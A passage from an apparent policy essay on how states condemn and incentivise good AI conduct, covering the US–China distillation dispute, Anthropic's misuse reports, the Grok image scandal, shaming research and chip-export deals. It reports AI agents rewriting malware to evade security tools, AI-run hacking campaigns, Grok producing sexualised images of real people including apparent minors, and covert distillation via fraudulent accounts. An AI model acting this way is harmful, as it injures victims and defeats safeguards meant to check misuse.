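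States face a harder choice over how much evidence to disclose. If State B shows how it read State A's military network, State A will block that access. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law does not oblige a state to publish the evidence behind an attribution, although a UN group of government experts had agreed in 2015 that accusations against states should be substantiated. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* recommends "reasonable transparency". An article in Just Security gives another reason for disclosure: lawyers use public attributions as a record of how states behave, so a false one can distort their view of customary law.

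### Warnings, private protests and indictments

Three other kinds of statement resemble an accusation but work differently. The first is a general warning. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a warning about AI-enabled hacking. They predicted that the most advanced models would transform both attack and defence within months. They asked business leaders to patch software faster, disconnect systems that do not need to be online, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access controls and rehearse for breaches.

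The Five Eyes agencies wrote that "adversaries" already use AI, but they identified no adversary, incident, evidence or legal rule. Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* (2026) called the statement "light on details" and said it mostly restated standard advice. The statement put no pressure on any state, and no state had to deny anything. Its advice could still reduce harm, because a hospital that patches its systems is harder for anyone to attack.

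Two months later the US National Security Agency (NSA), which had signed the June warning, joined the FBI and the Cyber National Mission Force in making an actual accusation. Their *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) identifies in its title the group, the country it is linked to and the type of target. The NSA was evidently willing to name attackers when it had a particular campaign to describe.

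A government can also protest privately. In April 2026 the US State Department sent its diplomats a message to raise with Beijing about Chinese companies copying American AI models, according to *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters report on a leaked cable, carried by Dawn. A private protest can contain every part of an accusation and lets the target change course without appearing to give in, but it doesn't inform victims or win over third countries.

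An indictment is a prosecutor's formal charge against particular people or companies under national law. One example, described in Jotwell, a journal of scholarly reviews, is the US charges in 2020 against hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security. An indictment usually states the act, the evidence and the rule in more detail than a diplomatic statement does, but the accused can avoid trial by staying in their own country. If State B indicted the officers who launched the agent, it would be alleging crimes under its own law, and it would still have to say separately whether State A had breached international law.

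### How condemnation could change behaviour

The most familiar way that public condemnation can deter violations is by damaging the violator's reputation. In the simple model of compliance, this loss of reputation, R, is the only loss that condemnation causes on its own. In that model's example, a violator gains 100 and loses 10, so condemnation would not deter it even if exposure were certain. R may be much larger for a company that needs customers, investors and operating licences, or for a government seeking foreign partners.

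Condemnation can also clarify a norm. Finnemore and Hollis argue that accusations can help build new rules, including customary international law, even if the accused never changes its behavior. Suppose State A ignored warnings about a private agent, and ten governments said it had breached a duty of due diligence. Their statements would be evidence that the duty is binding. If they called State A "irresponsible" instead, they would support only a voluntary norm.

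A third audience is other governments. The leaked April cable instructed US diplomats around the world to raise Chinese firms' copying with their counterparts, warn of the risks of using the resulting models and "lay the groundwork" for follow-up. Potential victims also benefit when an accusation describes the attacker's methods, because they learn what to look for. Eichensehr (2020), a law professor, lists stronger defences, deterrence and stability in cyberspace as the main goals of attribution.

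Finally, an accusation can be a step towards sanctions or countermeasures. A public demand to stop can serve as the call to comply that must precede countermeasures, if the accused is a state and the accuser identifies the breach. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced in April 2026, would combine public accusation with national sanctions. Officials would investigate who was extracting capabilities from American models, publish a list of those responsible, and consider export restrictions. The president could also freeze the listed firms' assets but would not have to. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that this discretion creates room to bargain, since the government could hold back if a firm stopped and gave verifiable commitments.

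The aims of public condemnation can conflict. A detailed statement may help victims but reveal how the accuser gathers intelligence, and a harsh one may please allies but make it harder for the target to back down. In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff and Smeets (2021) therefore argue that more public attribution is not always better. They advise governments to set a consistent goal and weigh the risks case by case, considering the operation, the actor behind it, the wider political situation, allies' positions and the law.

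### The dispute over distillation

The largest public dispute over AI conduct so far concerns distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers everywhere do this, often with their own models. American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing it covertly and on a huge scale with American models whose owners forbid it. They made this accusation in three stages during 2026, adding detail each time.

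| Date | Accuser | Accused | Evidence disclosed | Wrong alleged | Response proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | White House science office | Foreign entities, mainly in China | Little beyond a statement that the government had information | "Malicious exploitation" of American models | Share information with companies and explore ways to hold the actors accountable |
| July | White House science adviser and Treasury secretary | Moonshot AI | An outline of the methods and equipment | Theft of intellectual property | Possible sanctions and export restrictions |
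| September | NSA, FBI and the US cyber security agency | Six firms, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba | Models targeted, methods and approximate scale | Violation of American companies' terms of use | A coordinated response by government, industry and allies |

The July accusation followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, a powerful model that anyone can download. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information indicating that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build it. According to The Express Tribune (2026), Kratsios also alleged that the company had switched access methods to avoid detection and used servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said sanctions would be "on the table" for firms whose distillation amounted to theft.

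Kratsios objected to "large-scale, covert" distillation but called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). This distinction made the alleged wrong more precise, but it still left much to judgement because officials gave no threshold for "large-scale".

The September advisory disclosed the most. It accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models with millions of queries, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies also described how firms spread requests across accounts, cloud providers and resellers to hide who was sending them. AI companies could use that description to improve their defences even if Beijing rejected the accusation.

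None of these charges, as reported, cites a rule of international law. The agencies said that the Chinese firms had violated American companies' terms of use, which are private contracts. Officials also referred to stolen intellectual property, which is mostly governed by national law. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, a 2026 paper, also keeps to contracts and national law. It examines whether distillation could be copyright infringement, misappropriation of trade secrets or breach of contract, and says much depends on how the developer gained access to the stronger model.

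Even under American law, "theft" may be the wrong word. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that a distiller gets only a model's answers, not its code or internal parameters. An AI system cannot be an author under US copyright law, distillation does not in itself copy a patented method, and answers available to any customer are hardly secret. Sokhansanj thinks there is a stronger case against a firm that uses false identities to regain access after a company has cut it off. This may violate the US law against computer fraud, although merely breaking the terms of use generally does not.

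To allege a breach by China itself, the United States would first have to attribute the companies' conduct to the Chinese state. Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that, according to the advisory, the firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to CyberScoop, the agencies believed that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. Tacit encouragement falls short of the instructions, direction or control that Article 8 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility requires. A due diligence claim would instead require only that China failed to act, but the United States would have to show that the duty covers lost commercial advantage.

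A closer norm was available in the September 2015 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. The agreement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and China could reply that buying access to a chatbot is not theft. Still, it addresses commercial copying between these two countries, so appealing to it would have given Beijing something specific to answer.

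China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the whole charge, writing in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the American claims "lack any actual evidence, have no legal backing" and amount to a double standard. According to DW (2026), Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's performance came from original improvements to its underlying design. The ministry's objection about evidence was stronger in July than after the more detailed September advisory. Its legal objection is sound if the ministry means international law, but weaker if it means the American rules on fraudulent access.

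The ministry also accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, without naming any or publishing evidence. In at least one documented case, reported by Asia Times, the American company Thinking Machines Lab openly acknowledged using data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to help train its Inkling model. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 for download, so no one needed false accounts to use it. The example supports China's point that distillation is normal, but does little to counter the charge of covert access.

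After the September advisory, the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese AI firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). "Countermeasures" may not have its legal meaning here and could equally refer to retorsion.

There is little sign that the accusations stopped the conduct. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it reported campaigns by seven labs since February. The largest, which Anthropic linked to Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026). At that rate it would have matched the February total in under six days. These figures come from one company,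 and better detection could explain part of the rise. Distillation might also have grown faster without the accusations.

The firms had little reputational reason to stop. American businesses were increasingly choosing cheap Chinese models, and buyers who want a low price may not care how the developer trained them. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted from the start that the White House's plan would frighten Chinese labs. The accusations may have done more to prepare American officials and allies for later measures than to shame anyone in Beijing.

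### When AI companies make the accusation

AI companies often see misuse before governments do, because it happens on their own systems. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to hack about 30 organisations worldwide, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The company estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. It banned the accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities.

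No government seems to have publicly endorsed Anthropic's attribution of the hacking to the Chinese state, though a committee of the US House of Representatives asked the company's chief executive to testify. Officials may have lacked independent proof, and they may also have wanted to protect the easing of tensions that the United States and China had arranged the month before. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China opposes hacking.

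Anthropic's September 2026 report was broader. According to Otto, its most extensive case was an espionage campaign against more than 20 government and defence organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic called the operator Russian-aligned because its behaviour matched that of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. When security software flagged the operator's malware, AI agents rewrote it to escape detection.

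The term "Russian-aligned" leaves open whether Russia is legally responsible, because a group can share a state's aims and methods without acting on its instructions. Sophistication used to help investigators tell states from criminals, but Anthropic warned that it is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, since AI now lets lone activists run campaigns that once needed skilled teams. Even with firm proof of Russian control, governments might not accuse Russia of breaking the law, because international law has no general ban on peacetime espionage and many states practise it.

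Anthropic and the US government were more closely aligned on distillation. US agencies published their advisory on 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, and both documents named Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Russian-aligned case seems to have drawn no comparable joint accusation. This may be because Washington has a stronger commercial interest in distillation, although governments often take months to attribute an espionage campaign.

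Eichensehr argues that having many attributors, both governmental and private, is helpful, and favours adding an international body. Several independent investigations are more persuasive than one. Anthropic's September report is useful in this respect, but outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind it, and the company has a commercial interest in the distillation dispute because the labs it accuses sell rival models. An independent check of the logs would add more than a government statement that simply repeats the company's findings, because the statement would contain no new evidence.

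### Grok and the sexualised images

The clearest case of a company changing its AI after public condemnation began in late December 2025. Users of the social network X were asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

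Officials in many countries quickly condemned the images. French ministers reported them to prosecutors, and India's government gave X 72 hours to act. A European Commission spokesperson called the images illegal and "appalling". Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, called them "disgusting" and said every option was open. Musk accused critics of looking for an excuse for censorship.

On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office said this insulted victims by turning an abusive feature into a premium service. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed on 11 January. On 12 January Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. California's attorney general announced an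 investigation on 14 January. The same day, X said it would stop Grok's account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including paying subscribers, and would block such images in places where they are illegal.

The Philippines also blocked Grok. All three Southeast Asian governments restored access within weeks, after the company gave them assurances. The European Commission opened its own formal investigation on 26 January. xAI's changes reduced the problem, but journalists who tested Grok afterwards could still obtain some sexualised images of real people.

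The order of events suggests that the threat of regulation influenced X more than public condemnation did. X introduced a partial restriction after more than a week of condemnation, and a broader one only after two countries had blocked the service and regulators with the power to impose penalties had begun to act. Even the first restriction was not a response to condemnation alone, because regulators had already been in contact with X. But the public outcry made it politically easier for governments to intervene, and condemnation seems to have influenced X by prompting regulators to act.

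The accusers had several advantages that State B would lack in the hospital case. Anyone could see the images on X, and nobody disputed whose system had made them. Governments could cite their own laws on intimate images and child abuse, and their demand that Grok stop making such images was simple. International law played a small part because regulators that can fine or block a company don't need to rely on the UN Guiding Principles.

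### What studies of shaming have found

Most systematic evidence on condemnation comes from human rights, where researchers can compare many countries over long periods. *Sticks and Stones* (Emilie Hafner-Burton, 2008) examined 145 countries from 1975 to 2000, comparing public criticism by the UN's human rights commission, Amnesty International and Western news media with what governments did afterwards. Some governments improved their protection of political rights, such as voting, but killings, torture and other state violence often continued and sometimes increased.

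Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. A government may be able to change an election law but unable to control its police. Or it may substitute one abuse for another, such as by holding the election its critics demand and then terrorising the opposition to avoid losing. Similarly, if critics expose an AI developer's false accounts, the developer may buy access through a reseller, and a military criticised for running an agent could hire a contractor to run the next one.

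These results do not prove that shaming causes violence, because critics tend to speak up when a situation is already deteriorating. Hafner-Burton used statistical controls to reduce this problem, but no observational study can remove it. It is safer to conclude that governments can make visible concessions after criticism while their worst conduct continues.

The effect of condemnation also depends on who makes it. *The Relational Politics of Shaming* (2018), by Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten, examines tens of thousands of recommendations from the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments comment on one another's human rights records. Governments were gentler toward their strategic partners, but they were more likely to accept a recommendation from a partner than a similar one from another state. The states with the most influence over a government were therefore the least inclined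 to criticise it.

In *Punishing and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2022), Terman and Joshua Byun used the same review to study which subjects governments raise. They found that states tend to criticise rivals over sensitive matters that threaten the target's hold on power, such as political repression, and friends over safer subjects, such as the rights of women and children. A government that criticises both friends and rivals can therefore still be selective about the subjects it raises.

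Criticism from a rival can even strengthen the target at home. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, in *Citizens and Condemnation* (2019), used a survey that happened to be under way in China when President Barack Obama met the Dalai Lama in 2014. People interviewed after the meeting viewed political conditions in China more favourably than those interviewed before it, especially if they were strongly patriotic. Chinese leaders can present such criticism of their rights record as an attack on the nation. The Commerce Ministry invited the same view of the distillation charge by calling it "hegemonic behavior".

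Foreign criticism can increase public support for compliance rather than provoke a backlash. In 2022, Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz published survey experiments on the Paris climate agreement. Americans who read that foreign countries had criticised the United States for falling short became more supportive of compliance. The respondents lived in a democracy and were considering an agreement their own government had joined. Many AI disputes meet neither condition. The experiments also measured public opinion, which a government may ignore.

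Cyber operations are a closer comparison to AI, but there is less research on them. Finnemore and Hollis report that accused states either deny the charge or decline to comment, and do not change their behaviour. They judged this from the pattern of known cases, not from a statistical test like Hafner-Burton's. Restraint is also hard to observe, because outsiders rarely learn of an operation that a state decided not to carry out.

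The human rights findings apply only partly to AI. Those on how governments receive criticism from friends and rivals probably carry over well, since they don't concern the subject of the complaint. The estimates of how condemnation affects abuse carry over poorly. Human rights critics could usually point to treaties or widely accepted norms, but no general rule forbids building a dangerous agent. A secret training run may also leave no public trace, unlike torture, which leaves witnesses and bodies. Finally, a government that tortures usually wants to stay in power, whereas a company that copies a model wants to save time and money and may stop if copying becomes expensive.

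The research suggests that State B should ask one of State A's partners to raise the hospital attack, preferably in terms of a norm that State A has already endorsed. The evidence from the UN review is limited, because Terman and Voeten measured whether governments accepted recommendations, which a government can do without carrying them out.

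## Economic incentives for compliance

An economic incentive gives a government a reason to carry out a recommendation rather than just accept it, because the government receives the benefit only if it complies.

An economic incentive differs from aid because it is conditional on compliance. If State B helps pay for State A's data centres regardless of how State A uses them, State B may gain goodwill, but State A has no more reason than before to control its AI agents.

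An incentive also differs from lifting a penalty. Suppose State B stops selling chips to State A after the hospital attack and later resumes sales. State A has only regained the access it had before. A useful test is whether the offer gives the target more than it would have received if the sender had never made a demand. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn that leading AI states could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for concessions. For the target, such an offer works much like a sanction.

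If State B puts its promise in a treaty, it will need a legal ground to stop paying, so the treaty should state what ends the payments.

### Building the offer

In the variant of the hospital case where State A ignored warnings about a private customer's agent, State B first has to define the behaviour it wants. One condition could be that State A orders its cloud providers to cut off an agent within 24 hours of a credible warning and to preserve the records. This would be better than a promise of "responsible AI", which nobody could check. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for halting the largest AI training runs, likewise argues that without clear rules, inspectors cannot know what counts as a violation.

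State B then needs a way to check compliance. If the benefit is a supply of chips, it will want to know where the chips are, who has them and what they are used for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares methods for checking each. Location is the easiest to check. Trusted servers at known places can time a chip's response, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick response proves that the chip is nearby. This method is of little use while chips are in transit or storage.

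Inspectors who visit a data centre can learn more, but a determined smuggler may fool them. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

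Checking what chips compute is harder still. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. It concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices. For now, State B should tie payments to actions it can observe, such as a shutdown drill, rather than to the absence of secret training runs in State A, which it cannot confirm.

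State B should deliver the benefit in stages. It might pay a quarter of a grant when State A passes the necessary law, another quarter after a successful drill, and the rest over four years if annual audits go well. This limits what State A can gain by cheating and leaves it with something to lose at every stage.

Finally, State B must remain able to withdraw the incentive. Dennis and colleagues note that a provider can adjust or withdraw access to cloud computing as needed. Once State A has physical chips, however, State B can withhold only later shipments, spare parts and software support.

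### What a larger reward buys

In the simple model of compliance, an incentive of I = 60 worked only if the chance of detection was at least 0.83. If the sender raises the incentive to 140 and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls to 100/200, or 0.5.

Raising the payment from 60 to 140 is a big improvement for a sender that struggles to trace AI agents, but it is expensive. The sender pays the extra 80 to every target that complies, including those that would have complied for 60. If ten states qualify and nine would have complied for 60, the sender spends an extra 800 to change one state's decision. It also pays 140 to any violator it fails to detect.

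The political scientist David Baldwin observed in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971) that a promise costs the sender most when it succeeds, and a threat when it fails. If the gain from violating is 100 and the sender pays only on proof of compliance, an incentive of 100 is enough even if the sender never catches a violator, because the payment matches that gain. But this works only if violators cannot fake the proof, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly tried to do so.

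A state can offer incentives other than cash, such as permission to buy advanced chips. This permission may be worth billions to the buyer, and the state's own companies profit from the sale, but the state gives up some of its technological lead and some control over where the chips end up.

### Sharing the benefits of AI

Dennis and colleagues identify three things that states and companies could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. The resources include computing power, data and training for engineers. Sharing access could mean subsidising use of a leading model. One idea for sharing the money is the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits.

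A benefit gives states an incentive to comply only if it is conditional on compliance. Dennis and colleagues discuss a "grand bargain" in which countries would gain access to AI in return for following safety rules and keeping high-risk models from states outside the agreement. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives one precedent for such exchanges, the Nagoya Protocol, which can crudely be viewed as a deal in which countries are paid for access to their genetic resources.

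Benefit sharing might also slow a dangerous race. A state that is behind in AI may cut corners to catch up, but it has less reason to do so if it trusts the leader to share the gains. Sharing technology could have the opposite effect, however. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which shared technology narrows the gap and makes the lagging state more likely to race, because that state now has a chance of winning. Sharing money carries less of this risk, although a government can spend it on chips.

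The value of each benefit also varies by country. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, so a subsidised chatbot would do little for many of them. Cash is more flexible, but rich countries have a poor record of providing it. In 2023 only five of 31 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development met the UN target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid.

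### Certifying states

A second proposal would use trade to reward compliance. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggest an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies. To qualify, a state would have to adopt minimum standards for civilian AI and show that it could enforce them. The state's regulator might license any model trained with more than 10^24 computing operations, the firms that train such models, and the larger data centres. The organisation could monitor companies on behalf of small states that lack the staff to do it themselves.

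Certified states would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to them. Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar airlines from a country that falls short.

Punishing a violator is usually costly, so each state hopes another will do it. Trager and colleagues therefore propose making enforcement a condition of certification. A state that kept trading normally with an uncertified country could lose its own certificate. But if one of the largest markets left, others might follow, and the arrangement could weaken or collapse.

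Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties linked to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because many of those treaties were themselves about trade or finance. A ban on AI products from uncertified states would also have to comply with WTO rules or fit one of their exceptions.

The proposal works well for the version of the hospital case in which warnings are ignored, because a state that never acts on warnings would fail an audit. The proposal would not cover State A's military, since it applies only to civilian AI.

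### A conditional treaty and conditional markets

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ideally cover military systems too. The word "conditional" in the treaty's name refers to a pause in development, not to a reward. Public AI safety institutes would periodically examine any model that passed an agreed threshold of training computation. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to ensure development paused. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management, and cloud providers would report how much computing power their customers used.

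Scholefield and colleagues consider three incentives for joining a treaty: a shared research programme, benefit sharing and trade. They rate the last two as the most promising, but their list of treaty provisions includes none of the three. Negotiators would have to add an incentive that appeals to the United States and China, whose membership Scholefield and colleagues consider essential. Neither country needs subsidised access to someone else's AI, so the main benefit of joining may be the other's restraint.

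Countries without leading AI companies can encourage compliance by restricting access to their markets. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions that middle powers could admit AI agents only if they meet certain standards. One standard could be the paper's central idea, that an agent should carry out its user's instructions except where they would violate a particular treaty. A state could test whether an agent refuses to attack hospitals before allowing its developer to sell it there. Scholefield and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant systems out of the EU market, as a comparable use of trade.

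State B can start using market access as an incentive without State A's agreement. But this influences only developers that want to sell in State B, and only if its market is large enough to matter to them. It would not deter a military or criminals who run a downloaded model.

### What the chip deals required

The most ambitious attempt to trade chips for good conduct was a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that lasted four months. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most countries were in the middle tier, where each could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips over about two years, not counting small orders.

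A middle-tier country could double its chip limit if its government signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. A company there could qualify for up to about 320,000 chips if its data centres met American security standards. The conditions were fairly clear, and the rewards rose with compliance.

Whether the higher limit was an incentive depended on the country. Switzerland and India could previously import these chips without a licence, so for them it only softened a new restriction. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia had needed licences since 2023 and stood to gain a more predictable way to get the chips. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced its withdrawal. The Commerce Department objected that the rule burdened American companies and insulted dozens of friendly countries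 by treating them as second-tier.

The new administration preferred individual deals. That same week President Trump and the UAE's leader announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to align its security rules more closely with America's, prevent the diversion of chips, and finance American data centres at least as large as its own. In November the Commerce Department approved the first large sales. According to Times of AI, G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Humain, a company backed by the Saudi government, received similar approval.

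These approvals were also meant to win customers. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) calls them a repeatable model that encourages emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese. G42 had already shown that access could change a company's behaviour. Under American pressure it sold its stakes in Chinese companies and began removing Huawei equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it.

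Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025, is broader. It aims to secure supplies of everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries initially signed its founding declaration, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Members hope for investment and commercial cooperation. The State Department's stated goals include reducing "coercive dependencies", according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies central to global AI*. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes the aim as reducing reliance on China. Some observers see the group as a "club" whose members could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

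The UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026. The next month G42 announced plans to build an "assurance framework" for its American chips. G42 promised to verify where the chips were, report continuously on their authorised use, and track computing activity cryptographically, in line with American export controls. It hoped that other Pax Silica countries would copy the system. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

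Much of this was still a plan. After a meeting in March, the two governments reported that G42's secure computing environment was operating, but the company and its American partners were still "exploring" the system for tracking chips. The same statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), included a promise of continued access to chips for the UAE "with demonstrable security compliance".

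| Arrangement | Benefit | Main published conditions | International law among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tier framework, January 2025 | Higher limits on chip imports | Secure data centres, or agreements on export controls | Not directly, though some embargoes behind the lowest tier came from the UN |
| Gulf approvals, November 2025 | Advanced chips for G42 and Humain | Security and reporting | No |
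| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | Investment and supply-chain cooperation | Support for the declaration | No |
| G42's planned framework, February 2026 | Continued access to chips | Location checks, visible use, American export controls | No |

All four arrangements served American security and commercial interests. A condition about international law would have mattered in the UAE's case. Sudan had accused the UAE of complicity in genocide by arming a Sudanese paramilitary force, which the UAE denied. The International Court of Justice dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction ten days before the two leaders unveiled the campus. The published terms of the chip deals contain nothing about the allegation.

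Still, a state could adapt the same system. Knowing who is using which chips, and for what, could help it to enforce a rule against attacking foreign hospitals. To do this, the United States would have to write that rule into its licences and accept that an independent body might disagree with it about whether someone had broken the rule.

### Lessons from ozone and nuclear treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined rewards for members with trade limits on non-members. The treaty required countries to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members could not trade these chemicals with non-members, unless the non-member could show that it was following the treaty's rules. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply.

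China and India initially stayed out of the Montreal Protocol because substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals would be costly. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' additional costs, and both countries joined within about two years. The fund has received more than $4 billion, and developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it.

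In 1999 the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund agreed to give China $150 million over about a decade to close its CFC factories, in annual instalments that depended on verified cuts. Scientists also checked emissions by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

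Every UN member has joined the protocol, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it originally targeted. It is hard to say how much of this success came from the fund and how much from the trade limits. South Korea, a major exporter, joined partly to avoid the limits, while China and India responded to the money. Chemical companies had also developed substitutes they wanted to sell.

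Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, members promised "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to negotiate on disarmament. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s. The offer of technology is only part of the reason, because alliances, security guarantees and threats of punishment also restrained countries.

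States outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could also get some of the benefits it offered members. India, Pakistan and Israel did not join, yet all three belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency and can receive its technical assistance. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters allowed civilian nuclear trade with India even though it had tested nuclear weapons. Dennis and colleagues note that the permanent inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states has become increasingly contentious.

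AI resembles the nuclear case more than the ozone one. Refrigerators can work without CFCs, so countries could give up the dangerous chemicals and keep the benefit. With AI, as with nuclear power, much of the technology that provides the benefit also creates the danger. Negotiators of an AI agreement can still copy the Montreal Protocol's design, with staged payments, shared control of the money and trade limits that depend on each country's conduct. No government has challenged the Protocol's trade limits at the WTO, but a small group of AI powers could not count on its own limits going unchallenged.

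### Does paying for compliance reward threats?

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for two nuclear power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. Critics said it had been rewarded for threatening to build a bomb. In 2002 the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and the deal collapsed. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Defenders of the deal reply that the freeze stopped its known plutonium production for eight years, and that the United States and its partners were late delivering what they had promised.

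Badly designed rewards can also lead companies to do more of what the rewards are meant to stop. Under a UN carbon-trading scheme, chemical plants earned valuable credits for destroying a potent greenhouse gas that they produced as waste. Some appear to have produced more of the gas to earn credits for destroying it. An AI company might similarly start a dangerous project so that someone would pay it to stop.

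A sender can reduce this risk by offering the same terms to every state that meets the standard, and by measuring progress from a date before the offer. It should also avoid paying for what the law already requires. For example, State A has no claim to a reward for ending an attack on hospitals. State B could reasonably pay State A for something extra, such as admitting inspectors or sharing its logs, and rely on condemnation and countermeasures to stop the attack.

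### Can a target trust the promise?

The withdrawal of the tier framework showed how quickly a new government can end an offer. Even close allies have reason to worry about losing access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that allied governments and businesses lost access without warning. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare.

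An incentive is worth less to a target that doubts it will be delivered. If the target thinks it has a 50 percent chance of receiving a benefit of 140, the benefit is worth 70 to it. In the compliance model, the required chance of detection then rises from 0.5 to about 0.77, close to its level with a reliable offer of 60.

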